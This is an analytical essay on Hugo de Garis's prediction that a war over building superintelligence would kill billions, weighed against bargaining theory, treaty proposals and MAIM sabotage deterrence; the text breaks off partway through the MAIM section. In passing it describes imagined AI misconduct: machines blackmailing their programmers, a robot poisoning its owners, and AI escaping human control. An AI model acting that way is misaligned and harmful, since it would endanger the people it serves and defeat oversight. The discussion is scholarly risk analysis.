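# Could a war over building superintelligence kill billions? The "gigadeath" argument and its critics

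## What the gigadeath claim says and where it comes from

The gigadeath claim is the prediction that a war over whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will kill billions of people. It comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who developed the idea from 1989 onwards. He expects humanity to split into "Cosmists", who want to build such machines even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans", who want to stop them and will eventually use force. Humans do all the killing in this war, and the Terrans attack because they fear that an AI might one day exterminate humanity.

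"Giga" is the scientific prefix for a billion, so "gigadeath" means at least one billion deaths. De Garis has stated the prediction with varying confidence, even within a single text. He opens *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, by writing that the war "will kill not millions but billions of people". Later he calls a major war "likely", and elsewhere in the paper he writes only that the dispute "may lead to" one. The weaker wording is the one worth testing, since nobody could show that such a war is certain.

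### De Garis and his artificial brains

De Garis spent his career trying to build what he called artificial brains. By his own account in *The Artilect War* (2001), a book draft with the same title as the later paper, he studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked with computers in industry, and returned to university in Brussels at 40 to take a doctorate in AI. He bred neural networks, which are webs of simulated brain cells, by imitating natural selection in software. He generated a hundred random strings of bits, built a network from each, let each network move a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measured how far the legs walked. He then made the next generation from the strings behind the best walkers, with small random changes. In 1992 he realised that such strings could also wire up a reprogrammable chip, so the evolution would run at the speed of the electronics.

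He pursued this at a research laboratory in Kyoto until the end of 1999. He had announced plans for a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001, but the machine that the engineer Michael Korkin built for him was meant for nearly 100 million. After Kyoto, de Garis joined a laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001, and that September he moved to Utah State University (KurzweilAI, *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department*, 2001). In 2006 he left for China. He said in an interview (Nason, *Hugo de Garis*, 2007) that the bankruptcy had ended work on the old machines, which cost $500,000 each, and that his Chinese team was using $1,500 circuit boards instead. He worked first in Wuhan and then in Xiamen, where he had 3 million yuan to spend four years trying to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010.

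None of these machines approached human intelligence, and today's leading systems come from a different approach, in which companies train very large networks on enormous amounts of data. His engineering record therefore gives little reason to trust or dismiss his forecast about human politics. He has also published conspiracy writings in retirement, but they don't affect whether his argument about war is sound.

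### How the idea grew

*Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter by the writer Samuel Butler to a New Zealand newspaper, predicted that machines would come to rule over humans and called for "war to the death" against them. Butler wanted people to destroy every machine, whereas de Garis expects people to kill one another over whether to build the machines.

De Garis first set out the quarrel in two pieces from 1989. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in a magazine for AI researchers, de Garis (1989) predicted that the question of which species should dominate the planet would come to govern world politics, and he asked for a world conference on it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, published in a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) named the two camps, then "Cosmists" and "Terras", and foresaw a conflict on "a planetary and military scale". He gave no death toll for this conflict. The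 essay's "billions" of dead refer to a nuclear war, which he used as a comparison. He thought the physicists who first split the uranium atom had barely considered where their work might lead, and that AI researchers were about to repeat the mistake. He saw a possible way out if the Cosmists emigrated to a distant planet and built their machines there, although he suspected that some Terran politicians would refuse even this because the machines might come back.

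By 1997, escaping into space no longer avoided the war in de Garis's scenario. The magazine *Wired* interviewed him that August, and Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised the interview for a mailing list. In this version the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines, the Terrans pursue them "with intent to destroy", and the Cosmists have to develop weapons of their own as fast as they can. Finney contrasted this with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected machines to settle in space but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time.

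De Garis was predicting billions of deaths by September 1999, when *Artilects & stuff* (den Otter, 1999) relayed his statement that a war "killing billions of people" was "almost inevitable" before the end of the 21st century. The term came later. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), a short web essay from February 2001, referred to "gigadeaths", a figure he reached by extending the trend of past war deaths. The book draft of the same year used the word in the singular. In that draft, he wrote that he lay awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the outcome and had found none.

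The finished book came out in 2005. Two years later de Garis told Nason that gigadeath is the death toll he expects of "any major late 21st century war", whatever the war is about. His argument therefore makes two claims, that the dispute over AI would lead to a major war and that the weapons of the period would make any such war kill billions. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

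De Garis presented the argument to AI researchers in *The Artilect War* (2008), at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis that March. In a milder chapter, *The Artilect Debate*, De Garis and Halioris (2009) described a debate with "the potential to cause conflict on a global scale" and called for research to prepare people for it.

The two camps are the same in all these versions, but the political setting changes. In the 1990 essay, de Garis thought a world state able to enforce a ban was unlikely within 20 to 50 years, and in the 2001 draft he still expected the United States and China to compete as separate powers for decades. By 2007 he predicted a world government by the middle of the century, which would make the conflict a "global civil war". In the 2008 paper, the Terrans seize that world government in a coup and start a purge. De Garis was surer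 of his conclusion than of the events leading to it, so a fair test of the claim cannot rest on any one of his scenarios.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Many researchers expect it to come shortly before superintelligence. De Garis uses the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", which he apparently coined, according to World Wide Words' *Artilect*. He means a godlike machine trillions of trillions of times above the human level, which is well beyond the usual idea of superintelligence.

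That number comes from a comparison of raw processing speed. De Garis assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He then imagines a hand-held device that stores one bit on every atom and switches each atom in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. It would handle 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times as many as the brain, and a machine the size of an asteroid would handle 10⁵². De Garis conceded in his 2001 essay that speed and size do not automatically produce intelligence. The argument about war assumes only that machines become capable enough for many people to believe humans could lose control of them, and superintelligence in the ordinary sense would be enough for that even without these speeds.

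A Cosmist, in de Garis's glossary, is a person who wants to see artilects built and accepts the risk that they will wipe out humanity. A Terran holds that the only way to eliminate this risk is never to build artilects. Terrans would ban only AI above a certain level of intelligence, and they would go to war to keep the ban. De Garis adds a smaller group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains. Some of them hope this will end the quarrel, but de Garis expects the Terrans to see an advanced Cyborg as an artilect in human disguise and to treat the Cyborgs as enemies too. He counts himself on both sides, writing "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist".

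He also distinguishes two wars that readers often confuse. The "artilect war" is between humans, over whether to build the machines. The Terrans fight it to prevent a later "species dominance war" between humans and machines that have already been built, which de Garis gives the humans no chance of winning.

De Garis's Terrans plan what he calls a "first strike", which students of war would class as a preventive attack because the Terrans mean to act before the dangerous machines exist. In a preventive attack, the attacker expects a rival to grow stronger and prefers to fight now, while it can still win, although the rival has no attack under way. A pre-emptive attack is a strike against an enemy who seems about to strike. In June 1967, for example, Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground, believing that an Egyptian attack was imminent. A government that bombed a competitor's AI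 laboratories to keep it from reaching superintelligence first would also be making a preventive attack.

### How much a billion deaths is

A war that killed one billion people would kill about 12% of the roughly 8.3 billion alive in 2026. The Second World War, the deadliest war on record, killed 50 to 100 million people by the estimate in de Garis's 2008 paper, or roughly 2 to 4% of a world population of about 2.3 billion. A gigadeath war would therefore be ten to twenty times as deadly in absolute numbers and three to six times as deadly in proportion to population. A war that killed the same share of people today as the Second World War did would kill about 170 to 330 million.

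De Garis usually writes "billions", and even two billion deaths would be almost a quarter of humanity. His gloomiest passage, in the 2001 draft, describes humanity going to war with itself and killing itself off "(or almost)". A threshold of one billion deaths is therefore easier to meet than his own claim.

### Four links and two routes

The predicted war requires four things to happen in sequence, and they could happen in two ways. In de Garis's version, people who disagree about building superintelligence fight a civil conflict. In the other, a government attacks a rival state to stop it from building superintelligence first.

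| Link | Civil conflict | War between states |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute that cannot be settled | Supporters and opponents find no limit on AI that both can accept | Neither government will let the other reach superintelligence first, and they cannot agree on limits |
| Organised violence | Factions arm themselves and kill deliberately and repeatedly | One government sabotages or bombs the other's AI programme |
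| A major war | Armies join in, within countries or across borders | The victim strikes back, and strong states fight openly |
| A billion deaths | Weapons, and the hunger and disease that follow, kill at least one billion people | The same |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the four links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have already come true:

P(gigadeath) = P(dispute) × P(violence, given the dispute) × P(major war, given both) × P(a billion deaths, given all three)

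A story may be unlikely as a whole even if every step sounds plausible. To use invented numbers, if each of the four links has a probability of 80%, the whole chain has a probability of about 41%. If each has a probability of 50%, the figure is about 6%. Three links at 90% and one at 5% give less than 4%, because a chain can never be more probable than its least probable link.

The phrase "given the earlier ones" matters because the third link concerns a world in which people are already killing each other over AI in an organised way, or one state has just bombed another's laboratories. A major war is much more likely in that world than in a normal year. War between great powers is rare, so using its ordinary yearly frequency for the third link would be the opposite mistake and make the product too small.

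Each route has its own product of probabilities. The chance that at least one of them ends in a billion deaths is the sum of the two, less the chance that both do, so a reader who finds de Garis's civil war far-fetched has not refuted the conclusion. The routes can also merge. If opponents of superintelligence came to power in one country while another kept building it, the quarrel between Terrans and Cosmists would become a quarrel between two states with armies. De Garis's writings contain most of the elements of this scenario. He argues that military rivalry between the United States and China will prevent anyone from stopping the development of ever more intelligent machines, but in his account it is the Terrans who start the war.

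## De Garis's case: a war between those who would build and those who would stop them

De Garis expects a war because he thinks neither camp could accept the other's victory. Terrans would fear the death of every human being, and Cosmists would see a permanent ban as the loss of the most valuable thing humans could ever make. Two sides can compromise over taxes or territory by each taking a share, but de Garis calls the choice about artilects binary in the 2001 draft, since people will either build them or not. He also thinks each side's case is strong enough to win over millions of people.

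### Why the Cosmists would not give way

De Garis ranks what he calls the "big picture" argument first. Humans live for about 80 years beside one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, can hardly leave their planet and struggle to understand physics. An artilect might live for ever, travel widely and do science for billions of years. A Cosmist who finds this vision compelling comes to value humanity mainly as the species able to build something greater. De Garis imagines an alien visiting the Earth three billion years ago and altering the bacteria so that they can never evolve into plants, animals or Beethoven. He expects readers to call this a tragedy, and he thinks a ban on artilects would repeat it. The analogy leaves out the Terrans' main complaint, which is that artilects might kill people, who unlike bacteria have wishes about their own future.

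Cosmism would also serve as a religion. De Garis rejects the traditional faiths as superstition but thinks nearly everyone feels the impulse behind them. He sees an artilect as a god that a scientist could believe in and help to build. He compares Cosmism to early Islam, which gave the Arabs of the seventh century a common purpose and drove their expansion across North Africa. Believers of this kind are hard to buy off, and de Garis writes that their vision would inspire new Cosmists even if the Terrans had killed all the old ones.

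His arguments about economic and military momentum do not depend on anyone believing in a cosmic destiny. He imagines a world economy built on talking computers, household robots and teaching machines, which their owners replace every few years with cleverer models. Millions of people would earn their living from the industry. He expects its leaders to resemble the executives he has met at the World Economic Forum in Davos, whom he remembers as "mountains of ego", and to refuse to give up their life's work to calm the public.

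Defence ministries would resist even more firmly. Because the United States and China are rivals, both governments would protect their weapons laboratories against a hostile majority and answer public pressure with more secrecy. De Garis adds that alarmed researchers would resign and that the laboratories would then favour recruits with Cosmist opinions, which would leave the most dangerous work to the people least worried about it.

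The pursuit of money and security would give the Cosmists most of their power, but it would also make many of them easier to bargain with. A company that builds AI for profit might accept a limit that also bound its competitors, and a government that builds it for security might stop if it could check that its rival had stopped. Only the people who want artilects for their own sake would have no reason to accept such a deal. De Garis's war would therefore require these believers to keep control of a movement in which many others mainly want to protect their income or their country.

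### Why the Terrans would use force

The Terrans' case starts from self-defence. De Garis has them compare themselves to a householder who shoots a burglar who is killing his family, and to a government that sends troops against a dictator who is killing his own citizens abroad. In both comparisons the killing has already begun, whereas the Terrans would be killing people who had not yet harmed anyone, because of what those people's machines might do later. So the Terrans must also show that the danger is real and that nobody can contain it.

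De Garis took the most important of these from his own laboratory. He could measure how well his evolved networks performed, but he usually didn't try to find out how they worked, and taking one apart would have taught him little about the next. He expected artilects to be so complex that engineers would have to evolve them in the same way. Nobody could predict from such an artilect's structure how it would treat humans, so any figure the Cosmists offered for an "acceptable" risk would be a guess. Even testing a human-level machine in a factory might set off the disaster.

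Companies now train their networks by other methods, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. They write that automated training sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine a system's behaviour, and that nobody can say with certainty why a system made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

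They differ from de Garis's Terrans over the remedy. They would consider lifting their ban once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems of "alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. A Terran who insists on zero risk could never agree to this. But if most opponents want only a long delay, the Cosmists have something to wait for, and de Garis is wrong that the dispute leaves no room for compromise.

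The Terrans are angriest that Cosmists who built an artilect would be risking the lives of people who had refused to accept that risk. Many people who have no opinion about humanity's cosmic destiny would share this grievance. Even a distant colony would not satisfy the Terrans, since the machines might come back, and in the 2001 draft the Terrans threaten to "vaporize" any colony that declares independence. De Garis also expects an inherited and partly irrational fear of unfamiliar beings to sway more people than any argument. He therefore thinks most people will become Terrans, although the audiences at his talks split about evenly.

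### How the quarrel becomes a war

In the 2008 paper, de Garis gives the simplest version of the escalation. Robots and other products grow cleverer every year, until their owners ask how clever they will get. The question spreads from specialists to the public, and political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. As the machines approach human ability, alarm turns into panic. People murder the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories, which hardens the Cosmists. The Terrans, who have been organising for this moment, seize the world government and begin a purge intended to kill millions. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, so they strike back quickly.

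If most people were Terrans by then, they could ban artilects by voting, and de Garis doesn't explain here why they would need a coup. The 2001 draft fills this gap. It begins with an accident that turns the public against the machines, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. The United Nations then tries to ban AI above a safe level of intelligence, but countries that depend on the industry hold out. De Garis thinks Japan might be one, because it would lose its livelihood if it obeyed the ban while Korea or China did not. Governments that enforce the ban put embargoes on the holdouts and spy on dismissed researchers in their homes, and fanatics assassinate some of the researchers. More accidents follow, until every government on Earth is Terran.

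The remaining Cosmists form a secret society. A few hundred of them leave for the asteroid belt, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order. There they work on artilects and on a weapon small enough to hide, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroys human brains. When the Terrans discover and threaten the colony, the Cosmists reveal the weapon. The resulting balance of terror may break down into war. If the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists starts again a few decades later. De Garis expects several such rounds and thinks the Cosmists will win in the end.

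The longer version better explains how a war could follow from a political decision, because a government that has passed a ban must still enforce it on people who refuse to obey. However, its death toll depends on the colony's weapon, since a few hundred fugitives can't kill billions of people without an invention that nobody has made. De Garis admits that the scenario is speculative, but says the details don't matter because many other scenarios would also end in gigadeath. Those scenarios add little support, because they rest on the same assumptions about hatred and weapons and would all fail if either were wrong.

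### The closing window

The Terrans attack before artilects exist because humans would have no chance afterwards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the deadline works. Suppose the Terrans value a world without artilects at 1 and a world with them at 0, and count the cost of a war as 0.2 whoever wins. They would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance in five years, when the Cosmists will be stronger. Fighting today is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to them, and fighting in five years is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Waiting makes sense only if the Cosmists might give up peacefully in the meantime, which would be worth the full 1. If q is the probability of that, the value of waiting is

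q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2

This is greater than 0.5 when q is above 37.5%, so Terrans should wait if they think a peaceful settlement is more likely than that, and attack if they think it is less likely.

Now suppose the Cosmists expect an attack and arm themselves, which cuts the Terrans' chance of winning a war five years from now to 20%. A later war is then worth nothing to the Terrans, and they should attack today unless they put the chance of a settlement above 50%. By arming for their own protection, the Cosmists have made an attack more likely. A ban that each side could check would make an attack less likely, because it would raise q.

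The Cosmists have much less reason than the Terrans to attack first. Delay helps them, so their best course is usually to hide and keep working, as they do in the 2001 draft. They would gain from striking first only if they expected a Terran attack that would leave them unable to respond. In de Garis's 2008 paper, they respond to an attack rather than start one.

The window also requires gradual progress. De Garis assumes that researchers will work out how intelligence functions piece by piece over several decades, which gives the public time to become alarmed and both camps time to arm. He concedes that machines might instead improve themselves so fast that they escape human control in seconds, which would make the debate irrelevant.

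Recent forecasts fall between these extremes. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033, and they think far more capable systems might follow within months or a few years. On that timetable, a Terran movement would have years rather than half a century to form and take power. It would also have to fight with roughly today's weapons, whereas de Garis bases his death toll on late 21st-century weapons. Governments already have armies, so a short window makes an attack by a state more likely than one by a popular movement.

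### Why the Cyborgs hasten the war

De Garis argues that the Cyborgs' hope of ending the quarrel could come true only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, and he expects millions or even billions of people to refuse. He also doubts that a Cyborg could stop at a modest improvement. By his figures, a few cubic centimetres of atom-scale circuitry would process 10³⁹ bits a second, compared with the brain's 10¹⁶, so the human part would supply about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. Even a one-cubic-millimetre implant would be about 10²⁰ times faster than the brain. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he described adding an implant of that size to a newborn's brain and said the baby would be "no longer human".

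This would bring the Terrans' deadline forward, because they would already regard a person with such an implant as an artilect. For them, the danger would arrive with the first successful operation, even if no laboratory had built a free-standing machine. The implants would also be invisible, and De Garis expects Terrans to grow paranoid when they can't tell a Cyborg from a human. He imagines them scanning the brains of people who want to leave the Earth and perhaps killing those found to have implants.

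All of this depends on atom-scale circuits that don't exist. Weaker implants that improved memory a little would produce many degrees of enhancement, with no obvious level at which killing would begin. They would also give many Terrans a friend or relative among the Cyborgs. De Garis may be right that partial enhancement would not satisfy either camp, but it could blur the line between them for a long time.

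### The arithmetic of stakes

Terrans who saw that time was running out would still have to justify mass killing. In de Garis's account, they reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than letting billions of people die. In the 2001 draft he compares them to Stalin, who accepted about 100,000 soldiers killed or injured for each major eastern European city that his army took from the Germans. But Stalin's army was fighting an enemy that had already killed millions of Soviet citizens, whereas the Terrans would be acting on a risk of future deaths.

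The Terrans' comparison treats it as certain that artilects would exterminate humanity, that the war would prevent this, and that the war would stay small. A fairer sum allows for doubt on each point:

expected lives saved = (N × r) − W − (e × D)

Here N is the world's population and r is how much the war lowers the probability of extinction. W is the number of people who die in the war itself, e is the probability that it sets off a nuclear war, and D is the number who would die in that nuclear war.

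Scher and colleagues report that in 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. A catastrophe need not kill everyone, but if the risk of extinction were also 20%, the expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive would be about 1.66 billion. The table shows the result for a war that kills 5 million people.

| What the war achieves | Expected lives saved from extinction | Deaths in the war | Expected deaths in a nuclear war | Balance |
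|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the whole 20% risk, with no chance of nuclear war | 1,660 million | 5 million | 0 | +1,655 million |
| Removes the whole risk, with a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion | 1,660 million | 5 million | 200 million | +1,455 million |
| Cuts the risk by one percentage point, with the same chance of nuclear war | 83 million | 5 million | 200 million | −122 million |

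If there is a 10% chance of nuclear war, the attack breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 2.5 percentage points. The danger of nuclear war therefore doesn't defeat the Terrans' argument by itself. How much safer the war would make people matters more, and de Garis's own scenario counts against the Terrans here because he expects the Cosmists to return after every defeat and eventually win. Such a war would only delay the machines, and the delay would be worth little unless people used it to learn how to build them safely.

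The calculation also compares war with doing nothing, but a Terran would have other choices. A treaty that cut the risk by five percentage points without fighting would save 415 million expected lives. A war would have to do better than the treaty to be worth considering, and starting one might destroy the chance of a treaty.

Terrans who counted everyone who might be born in the future could use this kind of arithmetic to justify killing almost any number of people alive today. Cosmists could do the same. De Garis has them value one artilect at a trillion trillion human beings, and at that value a chance of one in a hundred trillion of creating an artilect would outweigh everyone now alive. Each camp could then prove that the other's deaths were a small loss, but the people about to die would still have no reason to surrender.

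### Proposals to enforce a ban by force

Some current opponents of superintelligence also want governments to be ready to use force, but against computing centres rather than a class of people. The best-known call for this is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote for *TIME* magazine. He asked governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train advanced AI, with no exception for their own armies. If a country outside such an agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

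Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. The disagreement is partly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter wrote that nearly everyone would call the plan deranged if the risk were about 1%, and everyone would join the fight against AI if it were 50% or more.

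The sum above supports the first half of that remark. Eliminating a 1% risk would save 83 million expected lives, far fewer than the 205 million that would be lost in the war in the example. The second half is harder to support, because bombing one data centre might do little to lower even a 50% risk if other countries kept building.

On another forum, a supporter of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that the need for treaties "with teeth" did not make other extreme ideas acceptable. Someone replied that the article went well beyond enforcing a treaty, since Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed one. This objection is more troublesome for the plan's defenders, because a state that never signed the treaty has not consented to its penalties and would see an airstrike as an attack by a foreign power.

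Two later drafts would make the airstrike part of a legal procedure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty would let member states take "Protective Actions" when they had credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. They would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and they could not use it to take territory or change a government. An executive council would review each action.

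MIRI's own proposal has a similar article. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid war. The *Summary* says that states which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that inspections, a dispute procedure and an orderly way to withdraw would give them alternatives. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about such a treaty, Scher (2025) also discussed enforcement measures ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

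These plans differ from a Terran purge in substance as well as tone. Both drafts reserve force for member states, so neither would authorise a person to shoot an AI executive or burn a laboratory. They also target hardware, because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. De Garis feared that people might build artilects in their basements, which would force democracies to spy on their citizens. As long as advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips, governments can enforce a ban by monitoring the buildings that house them.

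That advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but they cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. They would therefore restrict research as well. Inspectors would interview scientists and monitor where they worked, and states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately sought to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but think that a race to superintelligence carries a greater danger of tyranny. Their plan stops far short of the witch-hunt in de Garis's 2001 draft, but it too would have governments watch individual researchers.

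The closing window also appears in the drafts. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips under inspection, but they admit that a country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly, leaving the others little time to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but would mean losing AI's benefits. With less time, countries would be under more pressure to bomb before investigating. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, in the hope that its accusers would wait for a ruling.

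The same draft justifies "pre-emptive" force by the right of self-defence, but it would allow force well before a superintelligence was about to appear. It presumes that anyone who trains AI without permission and above the limits is aiming at superintelligence. An attack on those grounds would usually be preventive rather than pre-emptive, and states find it much harder to agree that preventive attacks are lawful. In MIRI's version, a council decides unanimously, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either country could block a ruling against itself.

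Such a treaty might well lower the risk of war among its members, because inspections would give each one reason to believe that the others had stopped. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would have made no such promise and could treat a raid on its data centres as the start of a war.

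## The case from rivalry between states: attacking to stop a competitor's project

A government could order such a raid without any treaty, and without an opinion on whether humans should build superintelligence, simply because it feared what a rival might do after building it first. This second route to a major war does not require Cosmists or Terrans. Two governments that both want superintelligence and prefer peace could still fight, because neither would trust the other with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

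### Why a rising state cannot make a convincing promise

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to settle partly because they bluff about their strength and hide their weaknesses, so they may disagree about who would win. He thought disputes over things that nobody can divide were a less convincing cause of war, because governments can usually compensate the loser with something else. De Garis sees the choice about artilects as this kind of dispute.

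The part of Fearon's theory that matters most for AI concerns promises. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to leave its rival alone, and its leaders may mean it. But once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The declining state can see this coming. In Fearon's account, it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the declining side expects to lose more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

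Call the declining state A and the rising state B, and let everything they dispute be worth 100 points. If A fights today, it expects to end up with p₁ points before counting its cost of war, c_A. If it fights after B has grown stronger, it expects only p₂. That later war would cost B c_B points, so B would let A keep at most p₂ + c_B to avoid it. A therefore does better by attacking now if

p₁ − c_A > p₂ + c_B

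which is the same as

p₁ − p₂ > c_A + c_B

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the losses that peace avoids, counting A's from fighting now and B's from fighting later. The formula assumes that B will concede as much as it can bear. If B conceded less, A would attack over a smaller shift. The formula also leaves out anything B could hand over today and never take back, which would make A more patient.

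The table applies it to invented numbers.

| | Cheap war | Nuclear war, and B stays vulnerable | Nuclear war, but B will soon be able to disarm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected points from fighting now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A's cost of fighting now | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| A's expected points from fighting later | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B's cost of fighting later | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| Value to A of war now | 40 | 5 | 5 |
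| Best deal A could get later | 30 | 46 | 3 |
| A's better choice | Attack | Wait | Attack |

When war does little damage, A attacks because it would lose 30 points from the shift and peace would save only 20. B would promise A 45 points forever to prevent the attack. But after the shift, B would rather fight than let A keep more than 30, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

Nuclear weapons change the result. A nuclear war now would leave A with 5 of the 100 points, so almost any later settlement is better. Even if A expected to lose a later war almost completely, B would concede up to 46 points to escape nuclear damage worth 45. A attacks only if it thinks B will soon be able to destroy or block its nuclear weapons, because B would then have little to fear from a war and waiting would leave A with fewer than 5 points. If B's project might fail and leave A with its present 50 points,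 A should wait unless it puts the chance of B's success above about 96%.

Leaders would usually have options other than nuclear war or surrender, though. They could bomb a few buildings and hope the victim would not answer with nuclear weapons. Suppose B has a 40% chance of gaining the power to disarm A, which makes waiting worth 31.2 points to A. A strike that would end B's project for good, at a 30% risk of nuclear war, is worth 36.5 points, so A should strike. If a strike with the same risk only halved B's chance of success, it would be worth 29.9 points, and A should wait.

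A strike would probably only delay a competitor's project. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a model to estimate that even extensive attacks on computing hardware would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. A government could make up much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips. A delay of a few years might still matter a great deal to a state that expected to overtake its rival in that time.

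### Could superintelligence cancel a nuclear deterrent?

The nuclear case depends on whether AI could leave a nuclear power defenceless. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, list several ways it might. New sensors might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal nuclear submarines. AI might find every mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

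Fearon himself is less worried. In a chapter on nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that he may be right but reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". The bargaining theory supports their reply, since A's decision depends on what its leaders believe about the future. If they wrongly thought that their submarines were about to become visible, they would have the same reason to attack as if it were true.

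How quickly B gains its advantage matters as much as how large the advantage is. If it took 20 years, A could copy the technology, build more weapons or renegotiate step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a faster path, an "intelligence recursion" in which 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed all work on its successor. Even if AI research as a whole went only ten times faster than today, it would make a decade of progress in a year. B might begin that year with a small lead and end it far ahead, leaving A only months to decide what to do.

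### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect this danger to restrain governments. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The name is based on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state whether the rival loses control of the machine, which may kill everyone, or keeps control and can dictate terms to everyone else. They conclude that no great power would let such a project proceed, and that any government that started one should expect others to disable it. They think the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not either government realizes it.

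A state trying to stop a competitor's project could begin with espionage, such as reading a laboratory's internal messages. Next, an insider or a hacker might corrupt the training data or damage the system's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so that months of work produce a disappointing model. A precedent for this kind of sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the attacker could openly use cyberattacks to shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station, and then turn to missiles and bombs. The most extreme step is wider hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

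Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would probably never need missiles, because data centres are so easy to disrupt by other means. Protecting one is far harder, since nothing can currently defend an above-ground site against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes a precedent from March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

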